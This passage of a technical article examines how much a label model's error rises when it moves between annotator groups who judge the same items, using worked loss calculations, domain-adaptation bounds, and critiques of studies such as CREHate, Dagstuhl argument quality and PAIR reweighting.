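The excess log loss for the 60/40 comment is 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.08. The majority label changes, but the loss is small because the model gave the new majority label a probability of 40%. For the 95/5 comment, the excess log loss is 0.55 · ln(0.55/0.95) + 0.45 · ln(0.45/0.05) = 0.69. The loss is larger because 45% of the target group chose a label to which the model gave a probability of only 5%. A model that had learned nothing and always predicted 50/50 would have an excess log loss of only 0.005 on this comment.

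MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich, published simulations in 2025 in which unrepresentative annotator pools worsened models' calibration but left their accuracy largely unchanged. A project that tracks only accuracy would therefore miss the more damaging change.

The newspaper's rule of removing comments above 20% harmful gives yet another ranking. The 60/40 comment is above the threshold for both groups, so the flipped majority doesn't change the decision. The model gets only the 95/5 comment wrong. It predicts 5%, so the newspaper publishes a comment that 45% of the target group find harmful. Under the four-to-one costs, the expected loss is 4 · 0.45 = 1.8 for leaving the comment up and 0.55 for removing it. The newspaper should therefore estimate transfer cost with the loss or decision rule it will actually use.

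### Models that copy imperfectly

Real models don't match their source group exactly. For any distance d that satisfies the triangle inequality, a model Q has

d(A, B) − d(Q, A) ≤ d(Q, B) ≤ d(A, B) + d(Q, A)

The right-hand inequality holds because the route from Q to B through A can't be shorter than the direct route. The left-hand one applies the same rule to the route from A to B through Q. Both also hold for averages over many items. If a model's prediction for the bus-line comment is within 0.3 points of the non-residents' mean, it is between 1.1 and 1.7 points from the residents' mean.

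The lower limit matters most when the groups are far apart. Improving the model on source votes brings its target error closer to d(A, B), which can raise that error. A developer who has only source votes would not see the increase.

Absolute difference, total variation distance and Wasserstein distance all satisfy the triangle inequality, but squared error and KL divergence do not. A prediction of 2.9 is halfway between the two groups' means, and its squared distances to them add up to only 0.98, half the squared distance of 1.96 between the means. Taking the square root of the mean squared error restores the inequality. KL divergence has no equally simple fix. If a model predicts 80% on the comment where the source group's share is 95%, its KL divergence from the 55/45 target group is 0.16, compared with 0.69 for a model that predicts 95%. The 80% model is worse for the source group but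 much better for the target group, because it is less confident.

### When the items stay the same

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a well-known bound for models that move from one setting to another. Their opening example is a spam filter that learns from existing users' email and then serves a new user. Let h(x) be the classifier's answer for item x, either 0 or 1, and let f(x) be the share of a group that would answer 1. The error ε(h) is the average of |h(x) − f(x)|, which is the chance that h disagrees with a random vote. With S for source and T for target, the bound is

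εT(h) ≤ εS(h) + d₁(DS, DT) + min{ES|fS − fT|, ET|fS − fT|}

The term d₁ is twice the total variation distance between the two distributions of items. The last term is the average difference between the two groups' vote shares, taken over the source items or the target items, whichever gives the lower value.

If both groups judge the same items, d₁ is zero and the two averages are equal, which leaves

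εT(h) ≤ εS(h) + E|fS − fT|

This is the triangle inequality again, applied to each item and averaged. Swapping the groups gives the same limit in the other direction. If two groups' shares differ by an average of 10 percentage points, no classifier's error rate can differ between them by more than 10 points. The difference in error can equal the limit. For the bus-line comment, the shares differ by 0.4, and a classifier that answers "not offensive" has an error of 0.4 for non-residents and 0.8 for residents.

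Ben-David and colleagues expected the difference in labelling "to be small in practice", and most of their paper is about measuring the difference between items. This assumption is reasonable for spam if users mostly agree on what spam is but receive different messages. They estimate the difference between items by training a classifier to tell source items from target items, which requires no labels. For the newspaper's two groups, this test would show no difference, because both groups read the same comments. The newspaper would need to collect votes from residents to estimate how much worse the model would perform for them.

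Their main theorem replaces the difference in labelling with λ, the lowest combined error that any one classifier can have on the two groups. This version is less useful when votes are divided. If both groups split 60/40 the same way on every item, any classifier is wrong about at least 40% of each group's votes, so λ is 0.8, even though moving a classifier from one group to the other adds no error. The simpler bound correctly puts the added error at zero.

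In *Domain Adaptation*, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) extended these results from classification error to a wide family of loss functions. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves that a model can have low source error and represent source and target items the same way, yet still fail on the target. Making items look alike can't help the newspaper, because its source and target items are already identical.

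Posterior drift is the statistical term for a change in the distribution of labels for the same items. *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification* (2019) studies it assuming that each item's more probable label is the same in both groups. This assumption allows the shift from 95/5 to 55/45 but not the one from 60/40 to 40/60. *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift* (2025) notes that earlier work in this line kept the decision rule fixed, and instead models changes in the rule. Methods that rely on a fixed rule are therefore a poor choice when residents and non-residents have opposite majorities.

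### Adding a few target votes

Ben-David and colleagues also analysed training on a weighted mix of source and target data. If target votes have a weight of α, a perfect copy of the mix predicts α · m(B) + (1 − α) · m(A), and its transfer cost under squared loss is

(1 − α)² · (m(A) − m(B))²

Giving residents half the weight would therefore cut the added loss for the bus-line comment from 1.96 to 0.49. For the same weight, the reduction can be larger under log loss. A mix with 20% target votes on the 95/5 comment predicts 87%, which lowers the added loss from 0.69 to 0.31.

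With few target votes, their sampling noise offsets part of this gain. Suppose the newspaper knows the non-residents' mean exactly but has only one randomly chosen resident's rating. As an estimate of the residents' mean, the non-residents' mean has a squared error of 1.96, and the single rating has an expected squared error of 2.24. A mix with weight α has an expected squared error of

(1 − α)² · 1.96 + α² · 2.24

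This is lowest, at 1.05, when α is 1.96 / (1.96 + 2.24), or 0.47. Combining one vote from the right group with many from the wrong one therefore works better than using either alone. To choose the weight in practice, the newspaper would first have to estimate the difference between the groups from a larger sample of comments.

### Experts, students and crowd workers

Testing these bounds requires datasets in which different groups judge the same items, and few exist. In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 103 datasets that rate how good arguments are, of which only 24 included individual votes. They highlighted two in which separate groups had rated the same arguments, and used them to estimate how much performance is lost when the group changes.

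The Dagstuhl data contain arguments from online debate portals, rated from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Three experts each rated every argument, ten of 102 crowd workers rated each one, and 108 students with no experience in the field supplied the novice ratings. Romberg and colleagues used the 304 texts that the experts had accepted as arguments, along with 538 arguments from the other dataset, GAQ, that both experts and crowd workers had rated. They compared ratings of cogency (whether acceptable premises support the conclusion), effectiveness (whether the argument persuades its audience), reasonableness (whether it helps to resolve the issue) and overall quality.

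The table shows Krippendorff's alpha within each group and for groups pooled together.

| Data | Annotators | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dagstuhl | Experts | 0.372 | 0.314 | 0.437 | 0.443 |
| Dagstuhl | Novices | 0.230 | 0.208 | 0.197 | 0.233 |
| Dagstuhl | Crowd | 0.099 | 0.107 | 0.111 | 0.140 |
| Dagstuhl | Experts and novices | 0.114 | 0.098 | 0.134 | 0.126 |
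| Dagstuhl | Experts and crowd | 0.129 | 0.121 | 0.143 | 0.180 |
| Dagstuhl | Novices and crowd | 0.060 | 0.072 | 0.071 | 0.083 |
| Dagstuhl | All three | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.098 | 0.115 |
| GAQ | Experts | 0.175 | 0.272 | 0.258 | 0.254 |
| GAQ | Crowd | 0.156 | 0.148 | 0.154 | 0.173 |
| GAQ | Experts and crowd | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.150 | 0.165 |

Agreement was low everywhere, even among the Dagstuhl experts, who had developed the rating scheme. Romberg and colleagues emphasise that every pooled alpha is below that of the more consistent group in the pool, and conclude that disagreement across groups is high. This comparison is weak evidence, because pooling a consistent group with an inconsistent one would bring alpha below the consistent group's even if both groups had the same average opinions.

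Counting pairs of votes gives a better estimate of the agreement between groups. Three experts and ten crowd workers form 78 pairs, of which 3 are between experts, 45 between crowd workers and 30 between the two groups. If the pooled alpha is roughly an average over these pairs, the agreement between experts and crowd workers on overall quality is about 0.21, higher than the 0.14 among crowd workers. By the same calculation, the novices' agreement with either of the other groups is about zero.

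The novices are therefore the unusual group. They agreed with each other more than the crowd workers did, but their ratings had almost no relation to anyone else's. Inexperience is one possible reason, but Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, who collected the ratings for *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024), had also given the novices, who were students, simplified definitions. Some of the students also rated the wrong set of arguments. An error in matching ratings to arguments would produce the same pattern, so it is worth ruling out before blaming inexperience.

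### The transfer table

Romberg and colleagues then simulated a perfect model of one group and scored it on another. They used simulation instead of real training so that weaknesses such as too little training data would not affect the result. For the aggregated approach, they computed the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the absolute difference between the two groups' mean ratings of an argument, averaged over all arguments. For the perspectivist approach, they computed the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' label distributions for each argument and averaged it in the same way. Each cell of the table shows the MAE and then the Wasserstein distance. Both measures are symmetric, so swapping the two groups gives the same values.

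| Data | Groups | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dagstuhl | Experts, novices | 0.697 / 0.159 | 0.714 / 0.155 | 0.605 / 0.161 | 0.686 / 0.158 |
| Dagstuhl | Experts, crowd | 0.499 / 0.195 | 0.530 / 0.194 | 0.463 / 0.184 | 0.430 / 0.179 |
| Dagstuhl | Novices, crowd | 0.507 / 0.164 | 0.470 / 0.169 | 0.454 / 0.162 | 0.480 / 0.163 |
| GAQ | Experts, crowd | 0.697 / 0.111 | 0.751 / 0.122 | 0.629 / 0.110 | 0.659 / 0.109 |

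An MAE of 0.43 to 0.71 is large on a scale from 1 to 3. Romberg and colleagues plotted the Dagstuhl groups' mean ratings of overall quality against each other. In line with the agreement figures, the experts' and crowd workers' ratings followed the same general trend, but the two comparisons with novices looked effectively random.

The Wasserstein distances are much smaller, between 0.11 and 0.20, which could suggest that label distributions transfer more cheaply than mean ratings. The numbers can't support that conclusion, because on a common scale the mean Wasserstein distance is never below the MAE. Suppose we pair each rating x from group A with a rating y from group B, in any way that uses up both distributions. Then

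average of |x − y| ≥ |average of (x − y)| = |m(A) − m(B)|

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average |x − y| over all pairings, so it is also at least the difference between the means. For the bus-line comment, both are 1.4. Since the inequality holds for every argument, it also holds for the averages in the table. Yet the Wasserstein distance is below the MAE in all 16 cells.

Dividing the Dagstuhl errors by 2, the length of the rating scale, gives values between 0.22 and 0.36. These are still above the corresponding Wasserstein distances in every cell, so rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1 doesn't explain why the errors are larger.

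Romberg and colleagues write only that they calculated the distance "between the label distributions per item", and the guide to their released code refers readers to an analysis notebook. One possible explanation is that they confused ratings with shares. SciPy's *wasserstein_distance*, a widely used Python function, takes positions on the scale as its main inputs and the share at each position as separate, optional weights. If someone enters the shares as positions, the function still returns a number, but that number measures how much the lists of shares differ, regardless of which rating each share belongs to.

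For example, suppose that one third of the experts chose a rating of 2 and two thirds chose 3, while 30%, 40% and 30% of the crowd workers chose 1, 2 and 3. The correct distance is 0.67, but the mistaken calculation gives 0.20, which is close to the values in the table. If all experts chose 1 and all crowd workers chose 3, the mistaken calculation would give 0, although the correct distance is 2. This explanation is unconfirmed, and another form of rescaling could also have produced small numbers.

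The difference matters for one of the paper's conclusions. Romberg and colleagues observe that the Wasserstein distance is highest for the Dagstuhl groups with a comparatively low MAE, and take this as a sign of systematic patterns of disagreement. On the rating scale, the distance between experts and novices on overall quality would have to be at least 0.686, so the order of the groups could easily be different. The MAE column doesn't have this problem and can still be used by itself.

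### A perfect copy can be a bad model

Romberg and colleagues describe 0.714 and 0.751 as the worst cases of "the minimum MAE achievable" by a model that has learned one group's ratings perfectly. Each figure is the exact error of such a model rather than a minimum, since a different model trained on the same source group could have a lower error.

Suppose the experts' mean ratings of three arguments are 1, 2 and 3, and the crowd's are 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. A model that predicts the experts' means exactly has an MAE of 0.53 on the crowd's ratings, while a model that predicts 2 for every argument has an MAE of 0.13. Any model that pulls the experts' extreme ratings toward the middle would move closer to the crowd, and models trained on limited data often do this.

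By the triangle inequality, a model that is on average 0.2 points from the Dagstuhl experts' ratings of overall quality has an MAE between 0.23 and 0.63 on the crowd's ratings, compared with 0.43 for the perfect copy. The MAE can be as low as 0.23 only if all of the model's deviations from the experts' ratings happen to be toward the crowd's ratings.

A bound that holds for every model requires a different question. If a model gives each argument one prediction q and has to serve both groups, then

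|q − m(A)| + |q − m(B)| ≥ |m(A) − m(B)|

If a model makes the same prediction for two annotator groups, its errors for the two groups must add up to at least the gap between them. For overall quality, the gap between experts and novices is 0.686, so the error for at least one group is 0.343 or more. Only a model that makes separate predictions for the two groups can avoid this limit. Under log loss, the lowest average excess loss that one prediction can have across two equally weighted groups is their Jensen-Shannon divergence. This is 0.02 for groups that split 60/40 and 40/60, and 0.12 for groups that split 95/5 and 55/45.

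### How much of the gap is sampling noise

The table compares panels, and two panels will differ even if their members come from the same population. Let σ be the standard deviation of individual ratings of one argument. The difference between the means of two independent panels of n and m people then has a standard deviation of

σ · √(1/n + 1/m)

If the differences follow a normal distribution, their average size is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times this. A σ of 0.7 is plausible on a three-point scale, since it is what results when half the ratings are 2 and a quarter are at each end. For panels of three and ten, the average gap from noise alone is then

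0.80 · 0.7 · √(1/3 + 1/10) = 0.37

The observed gap between the Dagstuhl experts and crowd workers on overall quality was 0.43, and noise alone would produce a gap of about 0.37. If noise and real differences are independent and normally distributed around zero, the squares of their gaps add, so the real gap is about √(0.43² − 0.37²), or 0.22. Subtracting 0.37 directly would understate the real gap, because noise and real differences sometimes cancel out.

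The novice panels were smaller than the crowd panels. Each of the 108 students was assigned ten arguments, so the 320 arguments received at most about 3.4 sets of ratings each on average. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues obtained three or more ratings for only 248 of the arguments. The table applies the same correction to overall quality for all three pairs of groups.

| Groups | Panel sizes | Gap from noise alone | Observed gap | Estimated real gap |
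|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, crowd | 3 and 10 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Novices, crowd | 3.4 and 10 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Experts, novices | 3 and 3.4 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

These estimates depend heavily on σ. If ratings were spread evenly over 1, 2 and 3, σ would be 0.82 and noise alone would account for the whole gap between experts and crowd workers. If σ were 0.6, the real gap would be about 0.29. The experts had a higher alpha, so their ratings of the same argument probably varied less than the crowd's. If so, 0.37 overstates the noise.

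Noise is a less convincing explanation for the novices' results. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one person's rating, the mean of k ratings has a reliability of kα / (1 + (k − 1)α), or about 0.70 for the expert panels and 0.51 for the novice panels. If the two groups had the same underlying views, their means should correlate at about √(0.70 · 0.51), or 0.60. The observed relationship was effectively random, far below that level, so something other than noise made the novices' ratings differ.

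In the simulation, a perfect copy of three experts' mean ratings also reproduces the noise in those ratings. A model trained on many arguments would average out much of this noise, so its measured error on another group could be lower than the perfect copy's, even if it learned the experts' views faithfully. The noise in the target panel's ratings would remain, because the model is scored against them.

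### The split-panel baseline

A project doesn't have to assume a value for σ. It can measure the noise by splitting one group's votes at random and treating the two parts as if they were different groups. For the Dagstuhl data, the procedure could be as follows:

1. For each argument, randomly set aside three of the ten crowd workers.
2. Measure the gap between these three workers' mean rating and the mean of the other seven.
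3. Measure the gap between the three experts' mean and the mean of the same seven workers.
4. Average both gaps over all arguments, and repeat with many random splits.

Both comparisons are between three people and the same seven crowd workers. If the three experts are no further from the seven than three other crowd workers are, there is no evidence of a performance loss from transfer. The panel sizes have to match because, with a σ of 0.7, the expected noise is 0.37 for panels of three and ten but 0.39 for panels of three and seven. The same procedure works for the Wasserstein distance, which noise also inflates.

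This baseline contains the crowd workers' noise on both sides. If experts vary less among themselves, they could seem as close to the seven as other crowd workers are, even though their views differ. Under squared loss, each group's own noise can be removed directly:

estimated cost = (difference of means)² − s²(A)/n − s²(B)/m

Here s² is each panel's sample variance, with a divisor of one less than the number of people. For the bus-line comment, the estimate is 1.96 − 1.7/5 − 2.8/5 = 1.06, so noise may account for nearly half of the apparent cost. Estimates for single items are very rough, and some are negative, so only an average over many items is informative.

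The newspaper can also shuffle the group labels. There are 252 ways to divide the ten annotators of the bus-line comment into two groups of five. Across these divisions, the gap between the two groups' mean ratings averages 0.82 points. In 62 of them, about a quarter, the gap is at least as large as the 1.4 points between residents and non-residents. The ratings of this one comment, like its yes-or-no votes, are therefore weak evidence of a difference.

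Researchers already use random splits of raters to estimate how well a model could match one population. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated photographs of streets, and two raters of the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average. Over 2,000 random splits, the two halves' mean ratings correlated at 0.356. Because half a panel is noisier than the full panel, the Spearman-Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), converts this into a reliability of 0.525 for the full panel. The highest correlation to expect between any model and the panel's mean ratings is the square root of that reliability, about 0.7. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) uses 1,000 splits of about 30 people per concept, and a separate estimate from a variance formula came within 0.007 of the result.

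Such ceilings apply only to the population that supplied the votes. The street-safety paper states this explicitly, as does *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026). The latter computes its ceiling from half of each item's annotators and scores models on the other half, so that the ceiling doesn't fit the noise in the votes used for scoring. If a model beats the ceiling by more than chance allows, the paper treats this as a sign of an error, such as leaked test votes, rather than superhuman performance. A ceiling computed from non-residents' votes would neither limit nor guarantee a model's performance for residents.

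Correlations also don't capture the transfer cost of a constant difference between groups. If residents rated every comment exactly one point higher than non-residents, the two groups' means would correlate perfectly, but using the non-residents' means to predict the residents' would give an error of one point on every comment. A baseline for transfer cost should therefore use the same loss function as the cost itself.

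The random splits should keep each annotator's votes together. If R5 is lenient on every comment, splitting each comment's votes separately would spread that leniency over both sides and make the average gap look more stable than it would be with new annotators. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), taking account of each rater's behaviour across items raised the p-values in model comparisons. It also raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on a chatbot-safety dataset and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset. The same three Dagstuhl experts rated all 304 arguments, so the data can't show whether three other experts would have been as far from the crowd.

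## Trained models tested across annotator groups

The bounds for perfect copies show how much a model's error can rise when it moves to another annotator group. To measure the actual rise, the newspaper has to train real models and test them on both groups. Suppose it trains one model on non-residents' labels and one on residents' labels for the same comments, and gets these error rates.

| Trained on | Error on non-residents' labels | Error on residents' labels |
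|---|---|---|
| Non-residents | 20% | 32% |
| Residents | 26% | 28% |

The non-residents' model does 12 points worse on residents than on its own group. But even the residents' own model is wrong 28% of the time, so residents' labels are harder to predict whichever group the model was trained on. Moving the model to another group accounts for 4 of the 12 points, which is the difference between the two models in the last column. The other 8 points would remain even if the newspaper had used residents' labels from the start.

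Few studies train a model on each annotator group's labels and test it on every group's labels for the same texts. Most published studies omit either the within-group or the cross-group results, or use different texts for different groups.

### Five countries, one set of posts

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, built the CREHate dataset from 1,580 English posts. Five people in each of five countries labelled every post as hateful or not, and the majority vote became that country's label. Annotators in every country saw the same posts and definition of hate speech, but they were recruited through Prolific in Australia, Britain and South Africa, Mechanical Turk in the United States, and Tictag in Singapore. The instructions also asked them to think how people of their nationality would judge the post, so some votes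 may be guesses about what compatriots think.

All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts. Labels from any two countries matched on an average of 78.8% of posts, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain. Lee and colleagues compared these figures with the agreement between random panels. For each post, they repeatedly drew two groups of five from the 25 votes, ignoring nationality. Average agreement between countries was 2.58 standard deviations below the average for random panels.

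That difference is statistically clear but small. With 1,580 posts, the standard deviation can't be much more than one percentage point, so the random panels matched on at most about 81.5% of posts. At least 18 of the 21 points of disagreement between countries would therefore also appear between random panels of five. This baseline is slightly too high, because the random panels mix countries and so include some national differences.

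Lee and colleagues also found that pairs of countries agreed less when the cultural distance between them, a published index of differences in norms, was greater (correlation −0.66). The correlation shows little more than that Singapore differs from the other countries, because the four pairs that include it have distances from 2.2 to 3.8 and every other pair is below 0.5. Singapore was also the only country that used Tictag, so the effects of culture and platform are hard to separate.

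These are all differences in labels. Lee and colleagues also trained models on the labels, and the table shows the F1 score of one model, Twitter-RoBERTa, on each country's labels.

| Trained on | Australia | Britain | Singapore | US | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That country's labels only | 75.6 | 74.3 | 67.5 | 71.7 | 68.5 |
| All five, separate output per country | 75.6 | 77.0 | 72.3 | 76.8 | 72.6 |
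| All five, country tag added to the text | 78.5 | 79.5 | 73.5 | 76.1 | 70.7 |

The first row contains the within-group results, but there are no cross-group results, such as the British model's accuracy on Singapore's labels. The single-country models gave the same answer on 82.1% of test posts on average. Two models that differ on 18% of posts can differ in accuracy by 0 to 18 points on a given country's labels, so moving a model to another country's labels could lower its accuracy a lot or not at all.

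Adding the other countries' labels raised the average F1 from 71.5 to 74.8 with separate outputs and to 75.6 with tags. Both methods identify the country each label came from. Lee and colleagues did not test a model trained on all the labels without that information, so the gain may come simply from having five times as many labels. The tagged result is less certain because they shuffled the whole tagged dataset, possibly before splitting it. In that case, the training set could have included test posts with another country's label.

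Without further training, GPT-4 matched 95.3% of the American labels and 87.1% of the Singaporean ones on posts where the country's panel was unanimous. The older GPT-3.5 matched 82.6% of the American labels and 85.1% of the Singaporean ones. Nobody can say how much of either gap comes from moving the model to another annotator group, since the annotators behind these models are unknown.

Frenda, Basile and colleagues, in *EPIC*, trained separate irony detection models on labels from different generations and nationalities, and found that the models differed strongly. They compared each model's results on its own group's labels with its results on the aggregated labels. The aggregated labels include that group's votes, so this comparison understates how much worse the model would do on labels from a group that contributed nothing to its training.

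Other datasets could fill the gaps. D3CODE has judgements of offensiveness from 21 countries, DICES has safety ratings of chatbot conversations from the United States and India, and POPQUORN has labels from a sample chosen to resemble the American population. All three keep individual votes linked to the annotators' backgrounds.

### When the texts change too

Tests across languages come closest to testing a model from each group on every group. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) describes classifiers trained on each of 14 languages, tested on all the others and compared with classifiers trained on the test language. This design includes within-group results, but the language, the posts and their sources change along with the annotators. A model that fails on another language may therefore do so because it can't process that language well, rather than because the annotators judge differently.

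Comparisons between datasets have the same problem, and sometimes also lack within-group results. *Revisiting Hate Speech Benchmarks* (2023) tested models across three hate-speech datasets, GOTHate, HASOC19 and RETINA. It scored them by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random hateful post above a random harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5. A model trained on GOTHate scored 0.701 on HASOC19 and 0.609 on RETINA, while models trained on the other two scored between 0.50 and 0.53 on every dataset they were tested on.

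The grid has no entries for models tested on their own dataset. Those results are in a separate table, and the only score in both tables is the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. The GOTHate model scored 0.139 on its own dataset and 0.371 on HASOC19. The HASOC19 score is higher because the cross-dataset test reduced the labels to two classes, which made the task easier.

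### Groups targeted by abuse

The clearest difference in labels comes from HS-Brexit, a set of 1,120 tweets about immigration and Brexit. Three Muslim immigrants in Britain and a control group of three other people labelled every tweet. According to *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), the report on an earlier competition in predicting disagreement, the two groups split completely on 62 tweets. Each time the immigrants saw hate and the controls did not, whereas chance would have produced splits in both directions.

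Both groups followed the same guidelines, but the controls were researchers with experience of annotating language, so the groups differed in experience as well as background. With three people per group, individual habits could also look like group differences. Two models, each trained on one group's majority labels, disagreed on 40 of 168 test tweets. Both were scored on the same fixed set of test labels, so the results don't show how well either model predicted the other group's labels.

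Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) used a much larger dataset and held more of the conditions constant. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, three groups of raters judged the same 25,500 news comments, with the same instructions and through the same contractor. One group identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and the control group as neither. Five people from each group rated every comment on a four-point scale.

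The overall differences were small and went in both directions. The control group's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ group, and not significantly different from those of the African American group. On about 12% of comments, a group's mean rating differed from the control group's by at least one point. With panels of five, chance alone would produce such a gap on 11% of comments if individual ratings of a comment had a standard deviation of one point. Splitting the control group at random would have given a direct estimate of how often such gaps arise by chance, though only with smaller panels.

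Goyal and colleagues then trained a BERT model on each group's labels and tested all three on outside data. The table shows AUC.

| Trained on | Synthetic test set | HateCheck | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 0.973 | 0.746 | 0.903 |
| LGBTQ group | 0.987 | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| African American group | 0.972 | 0.709 | 0.914 |

Scores on HateCheck differed by up to 0.083 depending on which group's labels a model was trained on, but the order of the models reversed on Civil Comments. Other people labelled these test sets, so a low score may mean that a model has learned its own raters' views well and that those views differ from the test labellers'. The released data contain all 382,500 individual annotations, so anyone could run the missing comparison by training a model on each group's labels and testing it against all three groups' labels on held-out comments.

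### Experts and crowd workers

Romberg and colleagues' figures for experts, novices and crowd workers came from simulated perfect models, and here too there is little evidence from real models. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in German TikTok comments, a single expert relabelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous. A model that reproduced the majority label perfectly would therefore disagree with the expert on about 12% of these items.

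Part of that 12% is probably noise in the crowd's votes. The expert agreed with individual crowd workers more (kappa 0.65) than the workers agreed with each other (0.47), as one would expect if the expert applied much the same standard as the workers but more consistently.

Experts and crowds differ more on other tasks. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used comparisons of chatbot answers, each judged by two experts and two crowd workers. Even when the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too, the experts' label differed from the crowd's on 23.6% of 2,885 comparisons. Three language models that Jha tested as judges agreed with the crowd's labels more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 points. Jha did not train a model on either group's labels, so these gaps don't measure how much worse a model does when it is trained on one group's labels and tested on the other's.

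*Identifying Chinese Opinion Expressions with Extremely-Noisy Crowdsourcing Annotations* (2022) trains a model only on crowd labels, with the aim of matching expert labels. The model learns an embedding for each crowd worker and uses the average embedding to stand in for an expert. This makes sense if the workers' judgements scatter around the expert's, but the average will keep any habit that the workers share and experts lack.

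### Matching a new annotator to a known one

Researchers can also use a new annotator's labels to find a similar annotator in the existing data. Tavernor and Mower Provost (2025), in *More Similar than Dissimilar*, did this for emotion in speech. They trained a model with a separate output for each of 1,998 annotators of podcast recordings, who had rated activation (how energetic a speaker sounds) and valence (how positive). For each new annotator in three other datasets, they compared all 1,998 outputs with some of that person's ratings, then used the best-matching output, without further training, to predict the rest.

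The table shows the concordance correlation between predicted and actual ratings, averaged over annotators. This measure is 1 for a perfect match and, unlike ordinary correlation, falls when predictions are consistently too high or too low.

| Prediction | IEMOCAP | MSP-Improv | MuSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Activation** | | | |
| Random known annotator | 0.425 | 0.287 | 0.211 |
| Average of all 1,998 | 0.473 | 0.369 | 0.293 |
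| Best match | 0.520 | 0.415 | 0.367 |
| Aggregate model, fully fine-tuned | 0.489 | 0.360 | 0.248 |
| **Valence** | | | |
| Random known annotator | 0.315 | 0.235 | 0.283 |
| Average of all 1,998 | 0.429 | 0.333 | 0.446 |
| Best match | 0.452 | 0.329 | 0.458 |
| Aggregate model, fully fine-tuned | 0.569 | 0.397 | 0.410 |

Matching's gains look largest against a random annotator. The average of all 1,998 annotators is the fairer baseline because it needs no labels from the new annotator. Against that average, matching gained 0.05 to 0.07 on activation. On valence, it gained at most 0.02 and did slightly worse on MSP-Improv.

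The last row shows a model trained on mean ratings and then fine-tuned on the new dataset. It was better at predicting valence in IEMOCAP and MSP-Improv. Tavernor and Mower Provost suspect that it memorised which words go with which emotions, because actors in those datasets repeat the same scripts.

Using about 15 to 20 ratings per newcomer worked nearly as well as using all available ratings. The matches were also fairly stable. Over 30 repetitions with different data splits and random seeds, a typical newcomer's matches varied as much as if they had been chosen evenly from five to seven known annotators. But a good fit on a newcomer's first ratings only loosely predicted a good fit on later ones, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.54.

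The paper reports scores of 0.393 for activation and 0.398 for valence on the model's source annotators. Most of the matched results are higher, but the recordings changed along with the annotators, from podcasts to acted scenes and students' monologues, and some of these are probably easier to rate or predict. The higher scores therefore don't show that the model predicts new annotators better than the ones it learned from. To measure how much performance the model lost by moving to new annotators, Tavernor and Mower Provost would have needed an annotator-level model trained on each new dataset's own annotators.

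### Reweighting ten votes

Suppose a panel for one comment has eight people from group A and two from group B, and that 30% of A and 70% of B find the comment offensive. The expected share of "offensive" votes is

0.8 · 30% + 0.2 · 70% = 38%

If the target population is 40% A and 60% B, the share should be

0.4 · 30% + 0.6 · 70% = 54%

The majority label flips. Survey researchers correct for this by weighting each person by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel. Here a vote from A gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and a vote from B gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. The expected weighted share is then 54%.

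The correction makes the result depend heavily on two people. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted votes that would be as informative:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw² = 10² / (8 · 0.5² + 2 · 3²) = 100 / 20 = 5

The ten weighted votes carry only as much information as five unweighted ones. Weighting therefore raises the standard error of the share from 14 to 20 percentage points, which cancels most of its benefit for a single comment. The typical (root-mean-square) error is 22 points without weights, mostly because the estimate is 16 points too low on average. With weights it is 20 points, all from random variation. The weighted majority gives the correct label, "offensive", in only 51% of such panels, compared with 12% for the unweighted majority.

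Weighting is more useful for training on thousands of comments, where the noise averages out but the bias of 16 points would not.

If the newspaper can afford it, recruiting more people from group B works better. Five more votes from B would raise the effective sample size from 5 to 14, compared with only 5.2 for five more from A.

### Replicating votes with PAIR

A project can apply the same weights by copying votes. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) call their version Population-Aligned Instance Replication in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. It multiplies all the weights by a constant, rounds them to whole numbers and includes each vote as many times as its rounded weight. In the example, doubling the weights gives 1 for A and 6 for B, so the training data contain eight votes from A and six copies of each vote from B. These 20 votes still carry only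 as much information as five independent votes, so treating them as 20 independent votes would give a standard error half its true size.

Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR in the 2025 simulations mentioned earlier, in which unrepresentative panels worsened calibration but hardly affected accuracy. The panels differed only in their annotators. The researchers started with 3,000 tweets and the share of 12 annotators who found each one offensive. They then simulated two types of annotator, one less likely to find a tweet offensive and one more likely, both by the same fixed amount β, which ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points. The simulated population contained equal numbers of both types. The table shows the four panels they used to train models.

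| Panel | Votes from the less sensitive type | Votes from the more sensitive type |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, nine votes | 6 | 3 |
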